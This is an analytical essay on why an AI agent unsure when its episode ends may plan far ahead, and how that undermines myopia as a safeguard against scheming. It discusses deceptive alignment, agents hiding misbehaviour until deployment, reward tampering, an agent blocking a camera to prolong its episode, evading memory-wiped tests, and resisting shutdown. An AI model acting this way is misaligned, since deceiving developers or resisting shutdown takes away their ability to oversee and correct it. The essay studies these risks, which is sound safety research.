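# Why an AI agent unsure when its episode ends may act as if it has a long future

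## Short-sighted agents and the hope that they will not scheme

One hope in AI safety is that an AI system that gives weight only to its present task will have no reason to deceive its developers today for the sake of something it could have next year. Horizon uncertainty, which means not knowing how much longer the task will run, threatens this hope. If there is some chance that the task goes on for a very long time, most of what the system could gain may lie in that long continuation, and it may then behave as though the continuation were certain.

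### Episodes, horizons and expected value

In this field, an agent is a program that takes actions one after another and gets a response from its surroundings after each. For example, a chess program moves and its opponent replies, or a coding assistant runs tests and reads the output. One round of action and response is called a step. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning. They let the program try things, score the results with a number called the reward, and adjust the program so that actions that led to higher rewards become more likely. A chess program might get a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

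An episode is the stretch of interaction over which an agent's reward adds up, such as one game of chess. The horizon is the number of steps left in the episode. A program at move 30 of a game that will end at move 40 has a horizon of ten, which drops to nine after the next move.

Actions often have uncertain results, and the standard way to compare them is by expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A ticket that pays 10 with probability one half, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 5. An expected-value maximizer, an agent that picks the action with the highest expected value, would take that ticket over a sure payment of 4.

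Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, put these pieces together in the usual way. At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning aims for an agent that picks the action with the highest value of

r(i) + E[ γ·r(i+1) + γ²·r(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i)·r(T) ]

Here r(i) is the reward at step i, E stands for expected value, T is the last step of the episode, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards according to how far off they are. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away counts for 7.29. With γ at 1 it counts in full, and with γ at 0 everything after the present step counts for nothing. T appears in the formula as a known number, but often the agent has not been told its value.

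Saying that such an agent cares about reward means that it makes the choices the formula would give, whether or not anything like the formula runs inside the program.

### Scheming and the button

Scheming, or deceptive alignment, means behaving well in training in order to pursue other goals later. Suppose a company trains an AI system to keep its accounts, and the system has ended up with the goal of controlling as much money as possible. If it starts moving money to itself during training, the developers will notice and retrain it. It gets far more money by keeping honest books until it controls the company's bank accounts.

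Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave an early account of this pattern in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They expect such a system to stop pursuing its developers' objective once it believes that nobody will modify it for doing so. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) uses "scheming" only for systems that do well in training in order to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, aware of its own situation, and trained by the standard methods of the time.

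High scores in training do not show whether a model is scheming, because schemers score well too. OpenAI's alignment blog describes models that pursue whatever their grader rewards. Approval may be such a model's final aim, or the model may be scheming, seeking approval to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding modification or gaining influence.

The accountant's case involves giving up a gain now for a larger one later. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger (2021) reduce the problem to that trade-off. An agent can press a button, which gives it +1 reward in this episode and −10 in the next, or refrain and get neither. Xu and Hubinger assume that the agent's own aims match the reward, so that no other motive complicates the choice.

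An agent that counts only this episode presses the button, because pressing gives 1 and not pressing gives 0, while an agent that counts both episodes leaves the button alone, because pressing gives 1 − 10 = −9.

Xu and Hubinger want an agent that presses the button, even though a prudent person would leave it alone, because a schemer needs patience. They liken the set-up to the marshmallow test, in which a child who resists one sweet earns a second. The accountant that keeps honest books for now shows the same patience, giving up an immediate gain for the sake of a later one.

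### Why short sight looked like protection

A myopic agent gives no weight to what happens after a short limit, such as the end of its episode. Building such agents is attractive because it could protect against scheming even if their aims are bad. A myopic AI accountant with bad aims might cheat on its current task whenever cheating helps it immediately, but it has no reason to pretend to be honest now for the sake of a benefit next month. Its faults should therefore show up early, while developers can still correct them.

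*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes a test that could distinguish short-sighted reward-seekers from schemers. Developers put a system in an isolated container and honestly offer it full control over its own training process, including the power to set its reward to the maximum. A system that cares only about reward in the current episode should accept, even though accepting shows the developers what they have built. A schemer has reason to decline, to avoid being detected. The essay notes that the system may not believe the offer, which weakens the test a good deal, and that developers may teach it to disbelieve later offers each time they train against the behaviour the test reveals.

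Some researchers have tried to make agents short-sighted through training. One method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), sets the discount factor γ to 0, so that each action earns credit only for its immediate reward. To make up for the lost foresight, it adds a score from an overseer who judges how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram of this set-up to prove that the agent has an incentive to influence its current state and reward but no incentive to influence later ones.

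One experiment shows a benefit of optimizing one step at a time. An agent on a small grid has to push a block into a hole. A camera watches the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a block going in. The agent earns 1 for each block that goes in and loses 0.01 for every step it takes. The grid has two blocks, and the agent can score with both if it first uses one to block the camera's view, which keeps the episode running. The extra point is worth it if the detour takes fewer than a hundred steps. Agents that optimized over a longer horizon learned to block the camera. The agent that optimized one step at a time, guided by good approval scores, pushed in a single block as intended.

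This is a toy world, and Farquhar and colleagues do not oversell it. Their method leaves an agent free to cheat within a single step, and it gives up good strategies that no overseer would have recognized, such as the Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled top players at first. Still, the blocked camera is a useful example because the agent gained by making its own episode longer, which only an agent with some foresight has reason to do.

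### Why short-sighted training may not give a short-sighted agent

Developers choose how training assigns credit, but they do not directly choose what happens inside the resulting program. Xu and Hubinger therefore distinguish myopic training from myopic cognition. They say that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but cannot guarantee it, and they admit that nobody has precisely defined myopic cognition.

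The difficulty is that training rewards only behaviour. Carlsmith imagines developers who train a model to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. The model could learn the goal of getting coins in the next ten minutes, or the goal of getting coins over all time, which might produce the same behaviour in that window and so earn the same reward. Carlsmith sees some reason to expect the longer-term goal, because goals do not come with time limits. A model that has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem may end up with the goal that the problem gets solved, which does not expire after five minutes.

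However, training does penalize a long-term goal whenever the goal reduces reward within the window. In Carlsmith's example, a model spends its five minutes writing an impassioned letter to the world, calling for someone to solve the problem in the next century. It gets no marks, and training pushes it away from such conduct. But this pressure misses the most important case, a model that has worked out that good marks protect its long-term goal. That model would solve the problem and collect the reward, so training would have nothing to correct.

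Farquhar and colleagues make a milder version of the same point about their own method. They compare the method with language models, which learn to predict one word-fragment at a time yet write coherent paragraphs. The training algorithm also matters. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found that some nominally myopic set-ups taught toy agents to give up immediate reward for later reward.

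Xu and Hubinger found ways in which an agent might leave the button alone even if training works and it counts only the present episode. In one, the agent knows that a near-copy of itself faced the same button in the previous episode, and it expects the two of them to choose alike. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, which means a loss of 10 in the present episode. If it refrains, its predecessor probably did too. Refraining therefore gives up 1 but avoids losing 10, a net gain of 9 within the present episode.

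This reasoning is contestable. The predecessor's choice is over by the time the agent acts, so an agent that considers only what its own action causes will press the button. Xu and Hubinger suggest looking for ways to build agents that always reason this way. They also point out that a myopic agent could have the goal of not pressing the button, in which case its myopia would offer no protection, although they doubt that such goals will matter in practice.

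The most ordinary route is uncertainty about when the current episode will end, which an agent may have even without long-term goals or unusual views about its copies.

### What an agent may be unsure of

Carlsmith defines the episode as the period over which training actively punishes a model for failing to optimize. He warns that this period may not match the unit the developers have in mind, such as one conversation with a user. An agent could therefore be wrong about where its episode ends even when its developers think the answer is obvious.

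Three things are easy to confuse: how long the episode will last, which step the agent has reached, and whether the agent is in training or in deployment (real use).

Agents are usually unsure how long an episode will last. A chatbot cannot tell whether its user will send one more message or two hundred, and a coding agent may run until it finishes or until a time limit it cannot see. This uncertainty matters more when an agent has more power. In its essay, Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, so one transcript can contain two episodes and the work of many transcripts can make up one. It then asks how long a system that cares only about its current episode thinks that episode is. A system that gets its reward after one small job has hardly any time to seize control of anything, but one that treats its whole deployment as a single episode has a lot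 of time, and seizing control might become a workable way to get a high reward.

Carlsmith notes that a model may come to track time in keystrokes, simulated steps, or the amount of text it has handled, none of which corresponds neatly to calendar time. A user can take a week to answer a message without the model's count changing.

An agent may instead be unsure which step it is on. It could know that its episode lasts exactly a thousand steps but not whether it is at step 5 or step 995, perhaps because it remembers only the last few steps. Xu and Hubinger use a variant of the button to show that this doubt can also lead a myopic agent to refrain.

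An AI agent may be unsure whether it is in training or deployment because developers run the same model in both, and because a good test looks like real use. Redwood Research distinguishes systems that always act on the possibility that they are in training, however strong the evidence against it, from systems that give reward-related motives less weight as they become more confident that training is over.

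An agent may be unsure how long its episode is, which step it is on, or whether it is in training or deployment, and it can have any one of these doubts without the others. A chess program in a tournament may know the move number and know that it is not in training, but not know when its opponent will resign. One doubt can also cause another. If training episodes last ten steps and deployment runs for a thousand, an agent that cannot tell training from deployment, or has lost count of its steps, cannot tell how many steps remain. Doubt about length is the main reason an agent may act as if it has a long future. Doubt about the step or about deployment has the same effect when it leaves the agent unsure how much reward is still to come.

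Suppose the button instead gives +1 now and −10 at a later step of the same episode, if the episode lasts that long. Because the penalty now falls within the episode, a myopic agent counts it. Pressing the button nets +1 if the episode ends before the penalty arrives and −9 if it doesn't. What should an agent do if it cares about its whole episode but doesn't know how long the episode is?

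## The argument that long horizons decide the choice

An agent that maximizes expected value can decide whether to press the button without knowing how long its episode is. It needs only the probability p that the episode will still be running when the penalty arrives. Pressing gains 1 for certain and loses 10 with probability p, so its expected value is 1 − 10p. The agent presses if p is below 10% and refrains if p is above 10%. An agent that is 85% sure its episode will end before the penalty arrives therefore still refrains, because a 15% chance of losing 10 is an expected loss of 1.5, which is more than the sure gain of 1.

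The survival probability of a step is the probability that the episode is still running at that step. The choice about the button involves only one later reward, but an agent that plans a whole future needs a survival probability for every step.

### Survival probabilities as weights

Mandal, Radanović and colleagues (2023), in *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*, study agents whose episodes vary in length, as on an online platform where nobody knows in advance how long a visitor will stay. In their model, a random length H is drawn at the start of each episode, and the agent does not know H while the episode runs.

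The agent's total reward is r(1) + r(2) + … + r(H), which is awkward to plan with because the sum stops at an unknown place. One can instead let the sum run on forever and multiply each reward by a switch, which is 1 if the episode gets as far as that step and 0 if it doesn't. The total stays the same. On average, the switch at step h equals the probability that H is at least h, which is the survival probability S(h). Taking averages gives

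expected total reward = S(1)·r(1) + S(2)·r(2) + S(3)·r(3) + …

where r(h) now stands for the expected reward at step h.

This is the formula for ordinary reinforcement learning with survival probabilities in place of the powers of γ. If an episode has a 10% chance of ending after every step, the weights run 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, just as when γ is 0.9. An agent with no impatience then behaves like an impatient one, because the episode may end before it receives later rewards. Mandal and colleagues show that, conversely, any discounting whose weights never rise corresponds to some distribution of episode lengths.

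The identity holds under two conditions. First, the episode's length must be random and independent of what the agent does. If the agent can prolong its own episode, as the block-pushing agent did by covering the camera, it needs a separate set of weights for each plan. Second, the average length must be finite. Weights that shrink like 1/h² meet this condition, but weights that shrink like 1/(1+h) don't, because their sum is infinite.

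A steady 10% risk of ending at each step gives an agent reason to be short-sighted, since a reward fifty steps away counts for about half of one percent of its face value. If the survival probability instead drops early and then levels off, distant rewards can matter much more, because a small weight applied to thousands of steps adds up.

### A choice between earning and investing

Suppose an agent earns 1 per step. Its episode lasts 10 steps with probability 0.99 and 10,000 steps with probability 0.01. It can invest only at the first step. If it does, it earns nothing for the first 8 steps and 2 per step after that.

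| | 10 steps (probability 0.99) | 10,000 steps (probability 0.01) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep earning | 10 | 10,000 | 109.9 |
| Invest | 4 | 19,984 | 203.8 |
| Effect of investing | −6 | +9,984 | +93.9 |

Weighting each step by the probability that the episode reaches it gives the same answer. The weight is 1 for the first ten steps and 0.01 for the remaining 9,990. Investing gives up 8 at first, gains a total of 2 in steps 9 and 10, and then gains 1 in each remaining step, which adds 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9 after weighting. The expected net gain is −8 + 2 + 99.9 = 93.9.

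The long branch has a 1% probability, but if the agent keeps earning reward, that branch contributes 91% of the expected reward (100 out of 109.9). A plan that does well in the long branch will therefore usually beat a plan that does well in the short one.

The agent still thinks the episode will almost certainly end at step 10, and it knows beforehand that investing will leave it 6 worse off in 99 episodes out of 100. It invests anyway, as an agent certain of a long episode would, so an observer who sees the investment cannot tell which kind of agent made it.

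The argument also works with a probability far below 1%. Investing breaks even when 9,984 times the probability of the long branch equals 6 times the probability of the short one, so the long branch needs a probability of only 6/9,990, or about 0.06%. The agent could have overestimated the chance of a long episode sixteenfold and still be right to invest. If the long branch lasts L steps, the break-even probability is 6/(L − 10).

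| Length of the long branch | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 100 steps | 6.7% |
| 1,000 steps | 0.61% |
| 10,000 steps | 0.06% |
| 1,000,000 steps | 0.0006% |

Planning for the average length, 109.9 steps, gives the right totals here only because both plans' rewards grow in a straight line after step 8. Suppose the agent could instead earn nothing for 200 steps and 3 per step from then on. This plan is worth 294 in expectation, more than either of the others, but a planner with a fixed horizon of 110 steps would value it at zero. Mandal and colleagues warn that planning for the average length fails for heavy-tailed distributions, in which very long episodes keep a noticeable probability.

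A simulated agent's behaviour can change abruptly when later rewards gain weight. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), the agent could take a reward of 4 at every step or hold out for larger rewards later. With the discount factor γ at 0.4 or below, it always took the 4 and ended with 792. With γ at 0.6 or above, it held out and reached 33,000, the best possible total. At 0.5 it wavered between the two. If γ is read as the probability of surviving each step, a γ of 0.6 means a 40% chance of ending after each step and an average episode of two and a half steps. An agent that expects a short episode may therefore still hold out for later rewards if they are large enough.

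### What the argument assumes

The argument has no standard statement in the literature. Mandal and colleagues supply the identity, but their subject is learning algorithms, not scheming. *Non-myopia stories*, an essay from 2023, collects six ways in which AI systems might come to plan ahead, such as imitating far-sighted people or trading with other models, and uncertainty about the horizon is not among them. Xu and Hubinger come closest, starting from a neighbouring kind of doubt. Assembled from these pieces, the argument needs five assumptions:

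1. Value adds up over the whole episode without limit, so the nine-thousandth unit of reward counts as much as the first.
2. Long episodes do not become improbable faster than the stakes in them grow.
3. The agent maximizes expected value, even when the probabilities are very small.
4. What the agent does now affects what it gets in the long branch.
5. The choice cannot wait until the agent knows which branch it is in.

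The assumption about stakes and probabilities concerns the agent's beliefs. In the table above, each time the long branch becomes ten times longer, its probability can fall about tenfold and the agent will still invest. If the probability falls a hundredfold at each step, the longest episodes soon stop affecting the agent's choice. Maximizing expected value with tiny probabilities is itself controversial, since an agent that does so will accept near-certain losses for a tiny chance of a large enough prize.

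A long future affects a present choice only if the choice changes what happens in that future. The example makes this condition easy to overlook because it assumes that the doubled reward lasts forever. If the doubling instead ended after step 20, investing would gain only 4 in the long branch and still lose 6 in the short one, so the long branch would need a probability above 60% for investing to have the higher expected reward.

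However, what an agent does now can often affect how long it runs. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a mathematical account of an ideal general-purpose agent, notes that an agent's lifetime is usually unknown because people often decide how long to run it based on the quality of its output. Good early work can then make the long branch more likely. For an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step, raising the probability of the long branch from 1% to 2% adds 99.9 to its expected reward, about ten times its total reward in the short branch.

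The argument for investing also depends on the rule that the agent must invest at the first step or never. If the same offer were still open at step 11, the agent would do better to wait, since by then it would know it was in the long branch.

### Doubt about the step and about deployment

In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger reach a similar result for an agent that cares only about its present step. They change the button so that pressing gives +1 now and takes 10 from every agent at a step beyond 1,000. The agent does not know which step it is on. If it assigns probability q to being past step 1,000, pressing has an expected value of 1 − 10q, so it refrains whenever q is above 10%.

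The calculation is the same as for the ordinary button, but this agent refrains because it may already be one of the agents that bear the loss, and it does not care how long it will last. Myopia does not prevent this, because the loss would fall on the agent in the only step it counts. The threshold stays at 10% however long the episode might be, because the agent counts the loss once. The agent in the standing example adds up its gains over every remaining step, so its threshold falls towards zero as the possible episode gets longer.

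Xu and Hubinger also give an example in which two myopic players, Alice and Bob, face a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator −1, and if both defect, each gets −1. Defecting is never worse, so they defect. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the game swaps their actions, treating Alice as having done what Bob chose and vice versa. When one cooperates and the other defects, each then expects the average of 2 and −1, which is 0.5. Against a cooperator, cooperating yields 1 and defecting 0.5; against a defector, cooperating yields 0.5 and defecting −1. Each player now does better by cooperating whatever the other does, even though their preferences have not changed.

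By the same reasoning, an AI agent unsure whether it is in training or deployment might deceive because it expects to gain more than it gives up. Xu and Hubinger don't quantify this, but in a related passage about agents that expect their copies to choose as they do, they remark that the chance of getting deployed will be small but the expected benefit vast. Deployment corresponds to the long branch. An agent in a short training episode is in the same position as the agent in the standing example if it assigns a 1% chance to being at the start of a deployment a thousand times longer.

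One remedy they propose is an agent that never reasons about its own position and always believes it knows where it is. A commenter on their post replied that this means instilling one very specific belief, and doubted that developers can shape an AI's beliefs so precisely.

An agent's doubt about whether it has been deployed can also help its developers. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models a developer who runs N tests on an agent that may be misaligned. The tests look just like the real task, and the developer wipes the agent's memory between them. The developer deploys the agent only if it behaves well in every test. Once deployed, a misaligned agent gets R for behaving badly and −1 for behaving well. It gets nothing if the developer never deploys it.

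If the agent could recognize a test, it would pass them all and then do as it pleased. Since it can't, it has to behave well with the same probability p every time. It gets through the tests with probability p^N, and its average payoff once deployed is R − (R + 1)p, so it picks the p that makes p^N·(R − (R + 1)p) as large as possible. The answer is

p = N/(N + 1) · R/(R + 1)

With R at 4, the agent behaves well 40% of the time if there is one test and 72% of the time if there are nine. More tests make any given task more likely to be a test, so the agent gains more by pretending. But it also has more tests to pass, and it passes all nine only about 5% of the time.

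However large the prize R becomes in the formula, the agent in this model never has a better than even chance of getting through the tests. It gains from deployment only if it sometimes behaves badly there, and because it cannot tell deployment from a test, it must sometimes behave badly in tests too. A schemer that cannot tell when it is safe to stop pretending is in a much weaker position than the accountant that waits until it controls the bank accounts.

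The result still holds when the agent gets clues about whether it is in a test or in deployment, provided that every clue it could see in deployment also has some chance of appearing in a test. It fails if a clue appears only in deployment, and real deployments may contain many things that are hard to fake. Chen and colleagues also show that a random number of tests can have the same effect on an agent with an intact memory, but only if the developer is willing to deploy the agent at a point where a misaligned one is certain to misbehave. The model also assumes that the agent sticks to a plan it would have chosen beforehand, and that the developer can grade every test correctly. Chen and colleagues question the grading assumption for long tasks, where the most reward lies in the future.

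### Saving and scheming

Giving up reward now for more reward later is usually harmless. A chess program does it when it sacrifices a pawn, and a coding assistant does it when it spends its first hour reading the code. A longer horizon can even make an agent safer. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025), an agent with a limited budget picks a risky action when it has 100 rounds to play but not when it has 200, because preserving the budget is worth more when more rounds remain. The paper's concern is that an agent may plan over a shorter period than the people it works for care about, and take risks on their behalf that they would refuse.

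The investing agent in the standing example is a saver too. Its goal is the reward its developers set, and it misleads no one during the eight steps without reward. Suppose, though, that the agent does careful, honest work under observation during those steps, and that the 2 per step afterwards comes from something the developers would have prevented if they had seen it coming, such as taking over the computer that records its reward. Every number in the table stays the same, so we cannot tell the saver from the schemer by expected value. They differ in whether the developers would object to the later gain and whether the early good behaviour serves to stop them from interfering.

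An agent that wants only the reward of its own episode is not a schemer as Redwood Research uses the term. Redwood reserves it for systems that want some consequence of having influence through deployment, and calls systems that want that influence itself, or something close to it, fitness-seekers. This agent is a fitness-seeker. It doesn't plan past the end of its episode, but if it gives some probability to an episode that covers a whole deployment, it would look like a schemer to developers, behaving well while they watch closely and causing trouble later.

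### Long futures and staying switched on

The running example includes an investment the agent can make. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) offers a reason to think that real situations contain something similar for agents with many different goals. For most goals, an agent with a future does better if it keeps its options open, which it can't do if someone switches it off.

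Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny world in which the agent can go left or right. Each side has two places, and the agent can move back and forth between them. On the right it can stay in either place, but on the left it can stay in only one. They then take any assignment of rewards to places and shuffle it in every possible way. Whenever a shuffle makes left better, swapping the rewards of matching places on the two sides gives a shuffle that makes right better. The reverse does not always work, because the right side has an option that the left lacks. Right is therefore better for most shuffles, which is what "most goals" means in the theorem.

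The extra option affects the agent's choice only if later rewards have weight. With γ at 0, the agent considers only the reward of the next place, so if rewards are random, left and right are equally likely to be better.

Turner and colleagues' result about shutdown applies to the longest possible horizon, where an agent maximizes its average reward over an endless future. Such an agent ignores any reward it loses on the way and heads for the best state it can reach and stay in. Suppose there are 1,000 such states, each with a different reward, and one of them is being shut down. If the rewards are shuffled among the states, shutdown is the best state in only one of every 1,000 arrangements. By the same logic, most ways of assigning rewards in the video game Pac-Man favour staying alive, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's actual score.

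The agent in the running example has only a 1% chance of a long but finite future, but this is enough for it to lose a lot of expected reward if it is shut down. If it earns 1 per step and would earn nothing after being switched off at step 10, shutdown reduces its expected reward by 99.9. The agent would give up everything it earns in the first ten steps to prevent this, even though it thinks there is a 99% chance that the episode is about to end anyway.

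Turner and colleagues prove their theorems for optimal behaviour in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely, and trained systems are not optimal. They conjecture, but do not prove, that with γ close to 1, optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes how much follows from this. He first objects that "the agent will avoid shutdown" is a much weaker claim than "the agent will want to disempower humanity", which arguments about catastrophe have to establish. An agent might avoid shutdown to keep open the option of saving the whales. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who also finds that agents may favour keeping options open, but argues that disempowering people could close options off, for instance by leaving fewer agents to deal with.

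Thorstad's next objection is more damaging to the theorem. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can wander through but never leave, doing something harmless like counting sheep in each one. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. A defender can accept this, but then developers have an easy fix, which is to provide a Dreamland. Or the defender can say that any sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, but then the number of states was never a good guide to what an agent would want.

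Thorstad also objects to shuffling an agent's values. Most rearrangements would favour staying on, but that is weak evidence about an agent whose values came from training. He values helping an old lady across the street above robbing her. An agent with those two values swapped is possible, but he does not think he came close to being one, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of bad options does not bring him any closer.

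These objections weaken the claim that almost any far-sighted system would resist shutdown. They weaken the horizon argument less, because an agent that earns reward only while it is running does not have randomly shuffled values. That agent gets no reward after shutdown and some reward from every further step, so no theorem is needed to show that it loses by being switched off. Scheming does not require a goal of world domination either, since wanting to avoid being modified or replaced is enough. The theorem matters more for agents with other goals, and Thorstad is right that much depends there on what training instils.

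Thorstad also points out that agents can have more than one goal. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank to get it even if he could get away with it. In the standing example, suppose the investment requires the agent to deceive its developers, and the agent assigns a penalty of 100 to doing so. The expected gain is 93.9, so it stays honest. But the gain grows with the length of the long branch. If that branch still has a probability of 1% and lasts more than about 10,600 steps, the gain passes 100 and the agent deceives. A long enough future can therefore outweigh a fixed penalty, but not a flat refusal to deceive.

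## What the agent should believe about its remaining time

The running example assumed a 1% chance of a long episode, but an agent needs some basis for that number. A critic can reply that a sensible agent would give long episodes so little probability that they never affect its choices. The dispute is about the agent's prior, meaning the probabilities it gives to the possible episode lengths before it has seen any of the episode.

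*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) defines an effective horizon, which measures how far ahead a given prior makes an agent look. It is the number of steps, counting from now, needed to reach half the total weight of all future steps. If the weights are survival probabilities and the agent earns 1 per step, half of its expected future reward lies beyond the effective horizon.

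The investment in the running example gives up 1 per step for eight steps and gains 1 per step from then on, so it is worthwhile exactly when the effective horizon is longer than eight steps. The agent is 99% sure it will stop at step 10, but its effective horizon is about 4,500 steps.

### A steady chance of ending

Suppose the episode has the same chance of ending after every step, as when visitors leave a website at a steady rate. If s is the chance that the episode continues after each step, the agent expects 1/(1 − s) from earning and 2s⁸/(1 − s) from investing. Investing is better when s⁸ is above one half, which requires a chance of ending below about 8.3% per step, or an average episode longer than about 12 steps.

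At the 8.3% threshold, steps after the hundredth contribute less than 0.02% of the expected reward, and an agent that ignored them would make the same choice. Investing comes out ahead in any episode longer than 16 steps. At the threshold, one episode in four lasts that long, compared with one in a hundred in the standing example.

If an episode has a known, constant chance of ending at each step, the agent learns nothing about its remaining time from having lasted this long. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, gives the example of an excited atom that decays at a known rate. If the atom is still excited after fifteen minutes, your estimate of its remaining time should be the same as it was at the start.

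A steady rate would therefore be a convenient answer to the horizon argument, but designers have a reason not to build one into an agent. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), a paper on measuring machine intelligence, notes that an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 won't plan more than about 20 steps ahead, and rejects this because for every horizon some task needs a longer one. The agent may also not know the rate. If it considers every rate equally likely, its chance of reaching step h is 1/h, which is a form of hyperbolic discounting. That chance falls much more slowly than it would under any steady rate.

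### Tails that fall slowly

Suppose the chance of reaching step h is 1/h^p, where p is fixed. If p is 2, an episode is a quarter as likely to reach step 2h as step h, however large h is. Mandal and colleagues say that heavy-tailed episode lengths, which include these, often appear in practice.

An agent that has reached step t lasts another y steps with probability (t/(t + y))^p. Adding this up over every y gives an expected remaining time of about t/(p − 1), the elapsed time divided by p minus 1. Hutter, who calls this quantity the quasi-horizon, gets the same formula. For an agent at step 10, the numbers are roughly these:

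| p | Half of episodes end within | Expected remaining steps | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 steps | 5 | 4 steps |
| 2 | 4 steps | 10 | 10 steps |
| 1.5 | 6 steps | 20 | 30 steps |
| 1.1 | 9 steps | 100 | 10,230 steps |

With p at 1.1, the agent has an even chance of stopping within nine steps, but half of its expected reward lies more than 10,000 steps away, so the small chance of a very long episode determines whether it should invest. At the first step, investing is worthwhile if p is below about 1.26. At that threshold, the average episode lasts only four and a half steps. If the chance of stopping were the same at every step, the average would have to be twelve steps for investing to be worthwhile.

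An agent with p = 2 looks further ahead as it gets older, because its effective horizon is about equal to the number of steps it has already survived. Hutter likes this because nobody has to choose a time scale in advance, and he remarks that people seldom plan further ahead than about the number of years they have lived. The agent would turn down the investment at step 1. If the offer stayed open, it would do best to accept at about step 19, when it expects to last about 19 more steps.

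When p falls to 1, the expected remaining time becomes infinite, which is the case Mandal and colleagues exclude. An agent that expects infinite reward from both earning and investing can't use expected value to choose between them.

### Gott's rule

An agent that doesn't know when its episode ends can apply a well-known rule for guessing durations, which gives something that has lasted t steps a t/(t + y) chance of lasting at least y more. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott used this reasoning when he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He assumed that nothing was special about the moment of his visit, and so gave the wall an even chance of lasting between two and two-thirds and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later. *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993) applies the same reasoning to the human species and estimates its total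 lifetime at between 0.2 million and 8 million years, with 95% confidence.

This is the power law with p = 1, so the expected remaining time is infinite, but only if episodes have no maximum length. If no episode can exceed a million steps, an agent at step 10 expects only about 115 more. Raising the cap to a billion steps increases that to about 184.

But capping the episode length does not make the agent short-sighted. With the million-step cap, its effective horizon is still about 3,150 steps, although it has an even chance of stopping within ten steps. A cap of 33 steps would be enough to make the small investment in the running example worthwhile.

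If Gott's rule is a good guide to how long things last, the critic's reply fails, because an agent that follows the rule will look far ahead. Caves (2008), in a second paper on the subject, *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that the rule usually isn't a good guide. In a large group of things in progress, considered without regard to age, about half will be in the first half of their lives. But it doesn't follow that a particular thing whose age you know has an even chance of reaching twice that age. Learning its age only rules out total durations shorter than that age, and everything else has to come from what you already believed about its total duration.

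To test Gott's confidence in his rule, Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his physics department and picked the six that were more than ten years old. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it wouldn't live to twice its age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of living that long. Gott declined, saying he didn't bet. When Caves checked in 2008, all six dogs were dead.

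Caves shows that Gott's rule follows from one particular prior, in which the probability of a total duration T is proportional to 1/T², and that this prior suits cases where one can't identify any time scale. Most AI episodes have obvious time scales, such as a limit on the text a model can handle, a spending budget, or the length of an ordinary customer enquiry. An agent that knows about these and still uses Gott's rule ignores relevant information, like someone who uses the rule to give a 50-year-old a one-in-three chance of living past 150.

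### Priors that favour simple hypotheses

Theorists often give an agent that knows nothing about its world a prior that favors simple hypotheses. In Solomonoff induction, each hypothesis is a computer program, and each extra bit in the shortest version of that program halves the hypothesis's prior probability. The ideal agent in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* uses a prior of this kind.

A short program can describe an enormous number. Suppose a 200-bit program describes an episode of 10^1000 steps. A simplicity prior gives this hypothesis a probability of about 10^−60, but multiplying that by the length still gives 10^940 expected steps. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out the general problem in his 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*. The stakes in a hypothesis can grow much faster than its probability shrinks, so a simplicity prior doesn't prevent remote possibilities from dominating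 the expected value.

In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, Peter de Blanc (2007) proved that the expected utility of a computable utility function converges only if the function is bounded. He assumed that the agent gives a positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its data, and that these probabilities are bounded below by a positive computable function.

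The proof lists all programs in order and takes B(n) to be the largest output among the first n of them that finish. B eventually overtakes any computable function, because some program in the list computes that function. The hypotheses' probabilities can't shrink as fast as B grows. The agent therefore has infinitely many hypotheses whose utility exceeds one divided by their probability, so each adds at least 1 to the sum.

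de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts and observes over time. If the utility of what it perceives has no upper limit, the expected utility of every plan is infinite or undefined. More experience doesn't help, since any finite record fits infinitely many of the troublesome hypotheses. De Blanc thinks his most questionable assumption is that the agent cares only about its perceptions, which he compares to a person who cares about perceiving family and friends and not about the people themselves. For an agent that maximizes a reward signal, the assumption is natural.

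This theorem doesn't help the case for investing. If the agent were unsure only about the episode's length, investing would beat earning by an infinite margin. But its hypotheses also include worlds that reward agents for refusing to invest, and the huge terms on each side make the comparison undefined. De Blanc suggests using a smaller set of hypotheses or, perhaps most simply, bounding utility.

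### What training could teach an agent about length

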